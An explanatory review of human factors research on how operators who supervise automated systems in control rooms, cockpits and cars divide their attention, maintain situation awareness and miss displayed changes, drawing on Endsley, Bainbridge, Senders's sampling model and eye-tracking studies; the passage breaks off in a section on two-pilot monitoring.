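# Attentional demand and situation awareness in operators who monitor safety-critical automated systems

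## What operators who monitor automation do, and what situation awareness means

Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and where it is heading. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, use the term mostly for people whose mistakes can kill, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, reactor operators and anaesthetists. Many of these people now work with automation that handles the moment-to-moment control, while they watch it, adjust it and step in when something goes wrong. How well this works depends on how much attention the monitoring takes and what the operator knows when they need to act.

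### The job

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it in a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself, measuring the process and correcting it without waiting for a person. The looser sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a person's command into detailed actions. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen doors that were closing automatically.

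The workshop divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists a sixth, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. This addition matters because a person who has noticed something odd still has to find out what it is.

Control rooms are the classic setting for monitoring automation. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes one at a nuclear plant with several small gas-cooled reactors. Three reactor operators run two or more reactors each, a fourth operator looks after the conventional side of the plant, and a shift supervisor coordinates them. At Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, operators keep the accelerator's beam within safety and experimental limits. According to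 the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), their first task each shift is to become aware of the system's current state, with help from the outgoing crew.

An airliner has a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, who used to be called the "pilot not flying". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) assigns the pilot monitoring to watch the aircraft and its systems, call out deviations from the intended path and intervene if necessary. The pilot flying also supervises for much of the trip, since the autopilot moves the controls. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) breaks monitoring into steps. Pilots perceive the indications, interpret them, build them into a mental model of where the aircraft is and what it is doing, and compare that model with what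 they expected. A mismatch should trigger a correction. In one example, a pilot has reprogrammed the flight computer and expects a level right turn at constant speed, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot disconnects the automation and flies by hand.

Air traffic controllers supervise aircraft that pilots and autopilots fly. Radar and computers track the aircraft, and the controller watches the whole traffic pattern for pairs that will come too close. In supervised driving, people do a similar job with no professional training for it. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over, sometimes within a second or two.

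These jobs differ, but they have features in common. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that supervisors act intermittently more than continuously, and that their work involves more thinking than skilled movement. They also concluded that no supervisor can be aware of everything in the system at once, because it is complex and partly runs itself. A lot of later research has worked out this point in detail. Someone, or the design of the system, has to determine what the supervisor looks at.

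### Demand, workload and awareness

Attentional demand is the attention that a monitoring task requires. It rises with the number of things that change, how fast they change, and how hard each change is to see and interpret. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the task takes up. Unlike demand, workload also depends on the person, so the same approach to the same runway can take up all of a new co-pilot's capacity and leave a veteran captain with some to spare.

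Procedures, like equipment, add to demand. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. New radio frequencies and altitude clearances tend to arrive around that altitude, so the announcement took one pilot out of the loop when both needed to follow these changes, and the airline dropped the requirement.

Situation awareness was harder to define. At a conference in 1993, the air traffic specialist Lloyd Hitchcock collected definitions then in use and found writers who called it a skill, a sixth sense, and an up-to-the-minute cognizance of a system. His paper appears in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) gave the field a common vocabulary, and Wickens's *Situation Awareness* (2008) traced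 the theory's influence on training, error analysis and design. Some researchers still doubt that the concept refers to anything distinct, but even they mostly argue in Endsley's terms.

She distinguished three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, such as a pressure, an altitude, or a car in the next lane. Level 2 is understanding what those elements together mean for the person's goals. Level 3 is projecting what those elements will do next. The levels build on each other, so an operator who never took in a reading can hardly draw the right conclusion from it except by guessing.

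Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. Attention limits perception because a person can take in only a few sources at a time, so time spent on one display is time away from the others. Deciding and acting also draw on the same supply of attention. Working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine what they are currently thinking about, limits the higher levels, understanding and projection. To understand a reading, an operator has to relate it to other readings and to what he or she knows of the system. To project it forward, the operator has to keep all of that in mind while working out what will happen next. A novice who must do this item by item soon runs out of working memory.

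Experienced people do better than these limits would suggest, and Endsley hypothesised two mechanisms to explain why. One is the mental model, a stored understanding of how the system behaves, which lets people recognise what a familiar pattern means without having to work it out. The other is goal-directed behaviour, in which people know where to look because they know what they want to find out. However, a person can interpret good data using the wrong mental model. Air traffic controllers say that a colleague who has no picture of the traffic at all has "lost the bubble", but Hitchcock argued that a faulty picture causes far more trouble than an absent one. This was his judgement as a practitioner, and he had no counts to support it. If he was right, the typical failure is hard for controllers to notice in themselves, because they feel informed.

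### A leaking tank

A water tank can illustrate the levels of situation awareness. The tank supplies a process that draws 50 litres a minute. An automatic controller keeps the water level constant by adjusting an inlet valve, which passes 100 litres a minute when fully open. Flow is proportional to opening, so the valve is normally 50 per cent open.

Now the tank springs a leak, which worsens by one litre a minute every hour. The controller responds to each slight drop in level by opening the valve a little further, so that inflow again matches what leaves the tank:

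valve opening = (draw + leak) ÷ full inlet flow

After *t* hours the opening is (50 + *t*) ÷ 100, so it reaches 60 per cent after ten hours and 100 per cent after fifty. Throughout that time the level gauge reads normal. After that, the controller cannot increase the opening any further, and the level falls as the leak continues to grow.

Level 1 awareness here means seeing the valve's position and noticing that it has changed. The change is easy to miss because the valve drifts by eight percentage points over an eight-hour shift, too slowly for anyone to see it move. An operator who comes on duty at the tenth hour finds it at 60 per cent and may assume that is its usual position.

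Level 2 is inferring that there is a leak. The valve may also have opened further because the process is drawing more water, or because the supply pressure has dropped and the valve must open wider to pass the same flow. The operator can tell these explanations apart with two flow meters. If 60 litres a minute go in and only 50 reach the process, the other ten are going somewhere else, which suggests a leak. Level 3 is predicting what will happen if the trend continues. At the tenth hour, the valve has 40 points of travel left and is opening by one point an hour, so it will be fully open in 40 hours and the water level will then start to drop.

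Measured by the number and speed of changes, this fault demands very little attention, because almost nothing happens and it happens slowly. The demand comes from the difficulty of seeing the change and interpreting it. In a plant with hundreds of such loops, the operator also needs a reason to look at this one.

Endsley distinguished situation awareness from an operator's decisions and performance. In the tank example, an operator who fully understands the leak may still choose badly, say by leaving the repair to a crew that is not due for three days. Another may choose well but close the wrong valve. A third may have no idea that anything is wrong and still avoid harm because the plant happens to drain the tank for cleaning at the thirtieth hour. For the first fifty hours, the record of the tank's level is also the same whether or not the operator knows about the leak. Good performance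 is therefore poor evidence of awareness while the automation can still handle the leak.

Even so, awareness and performance are linked. In nuclear plants, according to *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), degraded awareness often shows up as a late diagnosis, the wrong procedure or poor team coordination. In aviation, ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as examples of failed monitoring, in which crews did not "observe and respond to" a critical event affecting the flight path. That phrase combines failing to notice an event with failing to act on it, which the tank example separates, and accident records often cannot establish which failure came first.

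### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), twelve years before Endsley's theory. In her account, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to remove the operator by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Almost everywhere, these include checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

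Taking over from automation requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with few actions and bring the output smoothly to its target, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output oscillates. Timing skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave operators less practised, and the emergency adds to their work.

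Bainbridge also observed that operators who run a plant by hand remember the results of their own predictions and decisions, in a form they can use for the next decision, but few raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up. She noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called by an alarm to a plant that has been running automatically has no time to prepare, and must act on minimum information or wait. In Endsley's terms, that operator may get level 1 from the displays within seconds and still lack levels 2 and 3.

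Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, yet they ask a person to monitor whether it is doing the job well. If the computer can weigh more variables than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge allowed that the operator might judge at some higher level whether the results look acceptable, but asked how the operator could do this if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions.

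That objection applies strongly to checking every decision, but less to catching large errors. The FAA recommends that airlines train pilots in "reasonableness checks", which use rules of thumb and ballpark figures to spot an output that cannot be right. A crude rule such as "at this draw the valve sits near 50 per cent" would expose the leaking tank within a shift or two, but only to someone who knows the rule. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) draws the same lesson from Bainbridge, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

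The tank illustrates her point that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change in the variable, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She wanted automation to monitor its own control movements for anything unusual and to fail obviously. For the tank, that would mean an alarm on the valve position as well as on the level.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's findings, some of them preliminary, and on her own knowledge of industry, rather than on a new experiment. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual control. Her paper is best read as a set of predictions. Some nearly follow from what the job involves, while others, such as how quickly skills fade and how long a person can watch a display that rarely changes, depend on measurements.

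### From looking to intervening

To save the tank, the operator must first look at the valve indicator, which competes for attention with everything else in the room. The operator must then notice that the reading has changed, which looking does not guarantee. Plants have long required operators to log readings by hand to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Next, the operator must understand what the change means, which takes knowledge of the plant and enough free working memory to apply it. The operator can intervene effectively only after completing these steps.

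An alarm can shorten the sequence by drawing the operator's attention straight to the change, but the operator still has to work out what the change means, and a late alarm leaves less time to do so. An operator who works out at the tenth hour that there is a leak has forty hours to find the hole and plan a repair. If the operator starts from a low-level alarm after the fiftieth hour, the tank level is already falling and the inlet valve is fully open, so switching to manual control would not help. The remaining options are to cut the draw from the tank or isolate the leak, and the operator may never have had to do either before.

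## How operators divide their looks among several displays

Some of the earliest research on how operators choose among displays took place in cockpits. In 1950 Fitts and two colleagues published a study of where 40 pilots looked during instrument landings. They took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and the length of each look as a measure of how hard the instrument was to read. Designers later used the results to move the most-watched instruments to the middle of the panel.

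Moray, who reviewed this research in the 1980s, offered another explanation, that the pilots may have looked often at certain instruments because their pointers moved fast. He relied on the work of John Senders, who had calculated how often a moving pointer requires a look, whatever its importance. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, point out that nobody could settle which explanation was right, because Fitts's team had not recorded what the instruments showed.

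### A time budget for the eyes

Senders started from the sampling theorem, a result in communication engineering. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency at which it varies, in hertz (cycles per second). According to the theorem, reconstructing the whole signal from separate readings requires at least 2W readings a second. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds (0.1 Hz), an observer who looks every ten seconds sees it at the same point each time and will think it is standing still.

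Each look also takes time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, multiplied looks per second by seconds per look to get the share of a person's visual attention that one display requires:

share of time = 2W × seconds per look

The observer's total load is the sum of the shares of attention given to all the displays. A look at an aircraft-type instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, including the time the eyes take to reach it, according to an estimate based on earlier experiments.

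An observer monitoring three dials with bandwidths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 Hz must look at them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a second, respectively. At 0.4 seconds a look, these 0.9 looks a second take 36 per cent of the observer's time. A fourth dial, with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz, requires one look a second, which takes another 40 per cent and brings the total to 76 per cent. A fifth dial with the same bandwidth would raise the total to 116 per cent, so the observer would have to cut the average look to about a third of a second or neglect some of the dials.

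Senders and colleagues proposed that designers add an instrument only if this sum would stay within the time available. At 0.4 seconds a look, an observer can make 2.5 looks a second, so the bandwidths on a panel can total at most 1.25 Hz.

The length of a look depends on how precisely the observer must read the dial. In the model it is

seconds per look = K × log₂(A ÷ E) + C

where A is the size of the signal's typical swing, E is the error the task allows, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C covers the eye movement and the shortest possible look. Suppose K is 0.05 seconds and C is 0.25. Reading a dial to within an eighth of its swing then takes 0.40 seconds, and reading it to within a sixteenth takes 0.45. For the three slow dials, that extra precision would raise the load from 36 to about 40 per cent.

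Some looks can be late even when the total is below 100 per cent, because the model treats the observer as a single channel that handles one source at a time. Displays that come due together therefore form a queue. If dials come due at random moments, an observer who is busy 76 per cent of the time will already be occupied with another dial about three times out of four when one comes due.

The 2W rule also does not account for delay in noticing a change. For the 0.05 Hz dial it requires only one look every ten seconds, so an observer who follows it exactly may learn almost ten seconds late that the pointer has crossed a limit. Sampling at that rate may be enough to reconstruct the signal afterwards but too slow for the observer to act in time.

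Few operators want to reconstruct a signal. They mostly check whether a value is above, below or within its limits, which Senders and colleagues called check-reading. For this task, looks should rise in proportion to bandwidth only if all the signals swing equally widely and have limits equally far from their averages. A dial with a tighter limit needs more looks than one with the same bandwidth and a looser limit. Bandwidth alone is therefore a poor guide to how many looks each display needs in a real plant, where some variables run close to their limits and others never approach them.

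Senders's team meant the theory for operators at or near full load. They considered underloaded operators harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. Bainbridge's monitors are underloaded. By the 2W rule, the slowly drifting valve on the leaking tank requires almost no looks.

### Experiments with four and six dials

In the first test, which Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. The pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, and the students pressed a key whenever one crossed a limit. A camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), following the line 0.05 + 2.44W, slightly steeper than the theory's 2W.

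Senders and colleagues then had five high-school students monitor six dials. The bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz and added up to 1.20 Hz, close to the calculated full load. The dials were about 12 degrees apart, so the students had to move their eyes to read each one, and they pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer went beyond 40 microamperes in either direction. After at least ten hours of training, how often they looked at a dial again rose linearly with its bandwidth, W, but much less steeply, following 0.18 + 0.61W.

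The flatter line is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the four bandwidths in the first experiment also added up to 1.20 Hz, so under the model the two panels imposed the same load. One proposed explanation is that observers need only W looks a second if they can see a pointer's speed as well as its position. This could account for a slope near 1, but not for a slope that changes with the number of dials. Senders suspected that forgetting was the cause. The six-dial panel included two very slow dials, and observers who forgot the last readings may have checked these dials again and so looked less often at the fast ones.

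The 1960s work relied on five observers and a film camera running at 12 frames a second, which is thin evidence for a general law, and for decades hardly anyone repeated it. Eisma and colleagues did in 2018, with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. The fitted line was 0.20 + 0.64W, almost the same as in the 1960s. The table compares the two fitted lines with the theory.

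| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks a second by the 2W rule | Five observers, 1960s | 86 observers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

People looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theory requires, and at the fastest about half as often. Part of the shortfall on the fast dials may come from how looks are counted. If an observer chooses dials at random in proportion to bandwidth, the next look often falls on the same dial, and a record of eye movements shows one long look instead of two. Senders and colleagues derived a correction for this, which lowers the expected rate for the 0.48 Hz dial from 0.96 to about 0.58 looks per second, not far above the observed rate. The correction also implies longer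 looks at faster dials, which matches the eye-tracking data. However, it does not explain the extra looks at slow dials, and it would worsen the theory's good fit to the four-dial experiment, where observers looked at the fastest dial about 1.6 times per second.

The two six-dial experiments gave closely matching results even though their observers had very different amounts of practice. Senders trained his observers for a long time because he believed they had to learn each signal's bandwidth before they could divide their looks sensibly. The students in 2018 had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial, yet the slope of their line was already 0.61 in the first video and had risen only to 0.68 by the seventh. Either people learn bandwidths within seconds, or something other than learned bandwidths was guiding the students' eyes.

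### The pointer's current state

Senders himself doubted that anyone looks at dials on a fixed schedule. In his 1983 thesis, he imagined someone reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls nearby. The closer the infant was to the edge at the last look, the sooner a sensible reader looks up again.

Senders and colleagues turned this idea, which they called conditional sampling, into a calculation. Suppose the observer reads a value Y, measured from the signal's average, and let ρ be the correlation between the signal now and the signal a time τ later. The best guess for the later value is ρY, and its uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's overall standard deviation. Right after the look, ρ is 1 and the uncertainty is zero. As time passes, ρ falls, the guess moves back towards the average and the uncertainty grows. The observer should look again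 when the chance that the signal is over its limit reaches the maximum tolerable level.

For example, suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, the observer accepts a 1 per cent chance that the value is over it, and the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. After reading a value exactly at the average, the observer can wait about 6.7 seconds before looking again. After a reading halfway to the limit, the wait is only about 1.3 seconds, even though the dial and its bandwidth are the same.

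Nobody could test this in the 1960s because the equipment did not record pointer and eye movements together. Eisma and colleagues recorded both in 2018 and found that people were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Pointer speed also affected where people looked, and a normally slow dial drew about as many looks as a fast one when both pointers were moving at about 40 degrees a second.

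The infant example cannot fully explain the effect of speed. In Senders's calculation, the observer uses the last look at a dial to decide when to return. But these students turned to a dial while its pointer was moving fast, which suggests that they could see the movement before they looked directly at it. Eisma and colleagues concluded that they detected it in peripheral vision, which is poor at detail but good at motion. If so, bandwidth might predict looking mainly because high-bandwidth pointers move fast more of the time.

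### Looking without peripheral vision

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by removing peripheral vision. Thirty-three students watched the same seven videos, each cut to 60 seconds, once with the whole screen in view and once through a round window that followed their gaze. The window was 8.3 degrees across and each dial 5.3 degrees, so a student looking at one dial saw only grey in place of the others. Nineteen students started with the full view and the other 14 with the window.

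The slope relating looks to bandwidth averaged 0.47 with the full view and 0.095 through the window, where the students looked at fast and slow dials almost equally often. The best student reached 0.34 with the window, still below the full-view average. A pointer's nearness to the threshold still had some effect on where the students looked, perhaps because a student who found a pointer close to the threshold stayed to watch it cross.

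The students also detected fewer crossings through the window, 31.1 per cent compared with 46.8 per cent with the full view. Some of that difference may reflect caution, since they pressed the spacebar less often through the window and made about half as many false presses. They also looked at each dial for longer, and Eisma and colleagues describe their monitoring as more passive. The window therefore changed more than the motion cues, so losing sight of the moving pointers cannot explain the whole fall in the slope.

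The results greatly weaken the claim that people divide their looks by learning each signal's bandwidth, at least when they are new to a panel. If the full-view students had relied on learned bandwidths, they could have used the same knowledge through the window. Some learning did occur, as the link between bandwidth and time spent on a dial grew stronger between the first and last 15 seconds of a video in both conditions. The share of crossings caught through the window also rose, from 29 per cent in the first trial to 34 per cent in the last.

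*Supplementary data for the article* (2023), the summary that accompanies the experiment's raw data, describes salience as the prime driver of attention, "rather than expectancies based on learned signal bandwidth". Salience is how strongly something attracts attention by its physical properties, such as motion. In the published paper, however, Eisma and colleagues concluded that salience and bandwidth both drive attention. This conclusion fits the data better, because even through the window the students looked somewhat more at the faster dials, and increasingly so as a video went on. Salience still clearly had the larger effect in this task.

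Experienced operators may divide their looks differently. The dials changed places with every video, so what a student learned about the dial in one position did not apply to the next video, whereas a control room keeps its layout for years. Senders's observers had at least ten hours of practice. Eisma and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with one fixed layout and many hours of practice spread over days or weeks, and they expect learned bandwidths to matter more under those conditions.

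### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens combined these influences in a model called SEEV, after the initials of its four factors. Eisma and colleagues describe it as a model of the probability that a person will look at a given area. That probability rises with salience, expectancy (the perceived likelihood that something there will change), and value (the importance of events there or the consequences of missing them). It falls with effort, the eye and head movement needed to look there. Senders's bandwidth enters the model as part of expectancy. Expectancy and value depend on what the person knows and wants, whereas the other two factors depend on the display itself.

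In the leaking tank example, the four factors can favour different displays. Suppose the valve indicator sits on a side panel, and next to the operator's main screen is a flow meter whose needle jumps with every stroke of a pump. The valve indicator has high value because it can reveal the leak early. But its reading drifts too slowly to be salient, the operator has to turn to see it, and after years of steady readings the operator expects no change. The flow meter moves all the time and is easy to see, and the operator expects it to change, even if none of the changes matters. Three of the four factors favour the flow meter, so an operator guided by these factors will mostly watch it.

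Evidence that effort affects where people look comes from the layouts in the dial videos. The easy layout had the two fastest dials in the middle of the screen, and the hard one had the fastest dials at the corners and the slowest in the middle. In the 2018 experiment, the slope relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00 with the easy layout and 0.44 with the hard one. Moving the fastest dial to a corner reduced looks at it from 0.55 to 0.43 a second, while looks at the slowest dial, now in the middle, rose from 0.13 to 0.25. The students caught 53 per cent of crossings with the easy layout and 48 per cent with the hard one. The 2023 experiment produced the same pattern, with full-view slopes of 0.83 and 0.21. Layout therefore has a large effect on where people look and a smaller effect on how many crossings they catch.

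Every dial mattered equally in the dial experiments, so they did not test the effect of value. In a 2005 doctoral thesis, Fleetwood varied value by giving participants different numbers of points for catching crossings on different dials. He also made dials flash and added a delay before a new dial came into view. These changes all affected how long people looked at each dial, though each of his three experiments had only five participants.

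Eisma and colleagues consider the experimental support for SEEV widespread, and cite work on pilots and drivers. However, they did not fit the model to their own data or compare it with rivals such as queueing models, and they noted as a weakness that its factors overlap. A high-bandwidth pointer moves faster and is therefore more salient, and people may also assume that a busy dial is important. The doubt Moray raised about Fitts's pilots applies here too. A correlation between looks and any one factor can be due to another, unless the experimenter varies them separately.

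Wickens and McCarley used the model to recommend matching salience to value, so that important events capture attention, and placing high-bandwidth sources close together, so that the eyes travel less. This advice does not depend on separating the model's factors exactly.

### What a look does not guarantee

In the 2018 experiment, the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the 2W rule requires, but they caught only 31 per cent of its crossings, against at least 47 per cent for every other dial. A press counted as a hit only if it came within half a second of the crossing. The students looked at this dial once every four or five seconds, so many crossings happened while they were looking elsewhere, and they had little warning because the pointer moved slowly. When an event needs a quick response, the timing of looks matters as much as their number.

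People can look straight at a change and fail to notice it, so looking at the right place at the right time is not enough. In a related study that Eisma and colleagues cite, participants could hardly recall the pointer angles immediately after a trial. They seem to have reacted to each crossing as it came, without building up a picture of the six signals. An operator would need such a picture to understand the situation or project how it will develop.

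People also see things they do not look at directly. In 1955 Senders and two colleagues found that observers could distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart almost perfectly with the dial as much as 40 degrees from the line of sight. While preparing the 2018 experiment, Eisma and colleagues tried larger dials with red, upright thresholds, and one participant performed the task satisfactorily while staring at the centre of the screen, where an eye tracker would have recorded almost no looks at any dial. Eye movements are therefore incomplete evidence of level 1 awareness and even weaker evidence of levels 2 and 3.

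## Why operators miss changes that are on the display

Operators miss changes for four main reasons. They may be looking elsewhere. They may look at the right display only after it has changed and not realise that it is different, which psychologists call change blindness. They may look straight at the change while attending to something else, which is inattentional blindness. Or they may be so absorbed in one problem that they stop checking anything else, which is attentional tunnelling. The reason affects which design changes will help. Moving an instrument to the centre of the panel, for instance, does not help an operator who already looks at it.

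The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed in 2009, killing nine people, were probably looking elsewhere when their aircraft slowed dangerously on its approach. A faulty radio altimeter had made the automation behave unexpectedly. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that the pilots were working through the landing checklist and trying to make sense of two contradictory speedbrake indications while their airspeed fell below its target.

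Change blindness occurs when people miss a change because something masks the flicker or movement that would normally draw their attention to it. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* lists events that can mask this signal, including a blink, an eye movement and a brief blanking of the screen. The observer must then compare the new scene with a memory of the old one, and may never have attended to the part that changed. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment in which a researcher stopped pedestrians for a conversation, and another person took the researcher's place while workmen carried a door between them. Only half of the pedestrians noticed. Similarly, a pilot who looks down at a chart while a word changes on the instrument panel may miss the change, because nothing is moving when the pilot looks up and the new word looks as normal as the old one.

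The standard demonstration of inattentional blindness is a video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a group of people playing with a ball. Almost half of the viewers who are following the play fail to see the gorilla. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, suggest that inattentional blindness also affected the crew of Spanair flight 5022. The crew used the correct checklist but did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position, and the plane crashed just after take-off. This explanation remains an inference because nobody recorded where the crew looked.

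More direct evidence comes from a NASA simulator study described in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025). The pilots flew with a head-up display, and two of the eight never saw an aircraft that had taxied onto the runway. The display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the window, so the instruments and the runway lie in the same direction. Eight pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and the head-up and conventional instruments also differed in format. Wickens and Long later compared identical symbols in the head-up and conventional positions, with more statistical power, and again found slower responses to an unexpected aircraft with the head-up display.

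Attentional tunnelling caused the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401 in 1972. All three crew members became absorbed in a suspected landing gear fault while the autopilot held a low altitude. One of them bumped the control column, which disengaged the altitude hold, and the aircraft descended for several minutes before hitting the ground. Tunnelling can also begin within seconds. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) cites a study by the French accident investigation agency BEA in which a pilot breaking off a landing concentrated on the climb for 22 seconds and drifted off course. The other pilot was busy with the flaps and didn't notice the drift either. In another case, a pilot setting values on a control panel overshot the target altitude of 2,500 feet, even though the co-pilot said aloud that they were passing 3,000.

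### Modes that change on their own

The bump to the control column on flight 401 changed the autopilot's mode, the setting that determines how the automation behaves and responds to input. A modern airliner has many modes, and pilots select only some of them directly. The automation selects others itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a pilot enters a new value in the flight computer.

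These changes are easy to miss because the aircraft often does nothing different at first. The change appears as a short text label on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of the main flight display that names the active modes. On the Boeing 747-400, a green box surrounds a new label for ten seconds. Two labels can differ only slightly. "VNAV PTH" means the aircraft will follow the programmed vertical path, including the descent, while "VNAV ALT" means it will hold its altitude even when it is due to descend.

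The controls can also mislead operators. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working for Boeing, Mumaw (2000) noted that pilots select modes on one panel and must read the active modes on another. A pilot who has just pressed a button may therefore assume that the selection took effect. If it did not, the first obvious sign may be that the aircraft fails to climb, turn or slow down as expected, which researchers call an automation surprise.

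### Where airline pilots looked

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the main eye-tracking study of this problem in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the 747-400 for two US airlines made a simulated flight in that aircraft from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each flight took about an hour, with real airline checklists, a controller on the radio and an experimenter in the other pilot's seat. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

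The pilots mostly watched what the aircraft was doing, meaning its speed, altitude and attitude. They spent only 2.5 per cent of their time on the mode annunciator, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display. Mumaw and colleagues report how often pilots failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds:

| How the mode changed | Changes not looked at within 20 seconds |
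|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| The automation changed it, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
| The automation changed it less predictably | 40% |

A rough calculation suggests how little the changes themselves attracted the eye. Spending 2.5 per cent of the time in glances of 0.40 seconds works out at one glance every 16 seconds. If the glances came at random moments, the chance of none falling in the 20 seconds after a change would be

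e^(−20/16) ≈ 0.29

The pilots missed slightly more than this 29 per cent, so they looked at new modes about as often as they would have if nothing had changed. The estimate is limited because real glances come in clusters, with longer gaps between them. Still, the pilots would have missed far fewer new modes if the display had reliably captured their attention.

Looking at the annunciator did not ensure that the pilots noticed a problem either. Three times in each flight, the researchers made it show a mode label that was wrong for that phase of the flight for several minutes. Of the 20 pilots, 11 looked at the first false label, 10 at the second and 10 at the third. In these 31 cases, only one pilot called out the error. The false labels did not affect the aircraft, so pilots who judged the automation by the aircraft's behaviour had no sign of trouble. Some may have read the label correctly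 without knowing that it was wrong.

In another event, the automation switched to VNAV ALT when the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, and in that mode the aircraft would not start its descent. Only four of the 20 restored the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label and done nothing, and the remaining seven either had not looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Many were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. The nine who looked may not have taken in the last three letters, which would be a failure of level 1 awareness, or may not have known what those letters implied, which would be a failure of level 2. Mumaw and Billman note that the eye-tracking data cannot show which failure occurred.

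Gaps in operators' knowledge of the automation are common enough to explain a good part of why they miss displayed changes. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by the automation (*Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*). Between 19 and 86 per cent of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the scenario.

Björklund and colleagues found similar gaps in monitoring in 2006, when six two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London. About 40 per cent of the 418 mode changes with usable eye data went unchecked for at least 20 seconds. Airline policy required pilots to look at each new mode and then call it out. They made only 146 callouts for 521 changes, 114 of them without first looking at the annunciator. In those cases the pilots were apparently announcing what they expected the automation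 to do, so their callouts did not serve as a check on the actual mode.

Other simulator studies gave different estimates of the attention the annunciator gets. Huettig and colleagues measured 4.7 per cent of viewing time in an Airbus A340. Dill and Young found that, during demanding approaches, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it about 12 per cent of the time. The 2.5 per cent figure therefore does not apply to every situation, and probably depends on the phase of flight, the type of aircraft and the method of counting.

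### Two pilots, one pattern of looking

A second pilot should catch some of what the first one misses. In the 737 study, the pilot flying checked 56 per cent of mode changes and the pilot monitoring checked 65 per cent. If their misses were independent, about 15 per cent of changes would be missed by both pilots (0.44 × 0.35).

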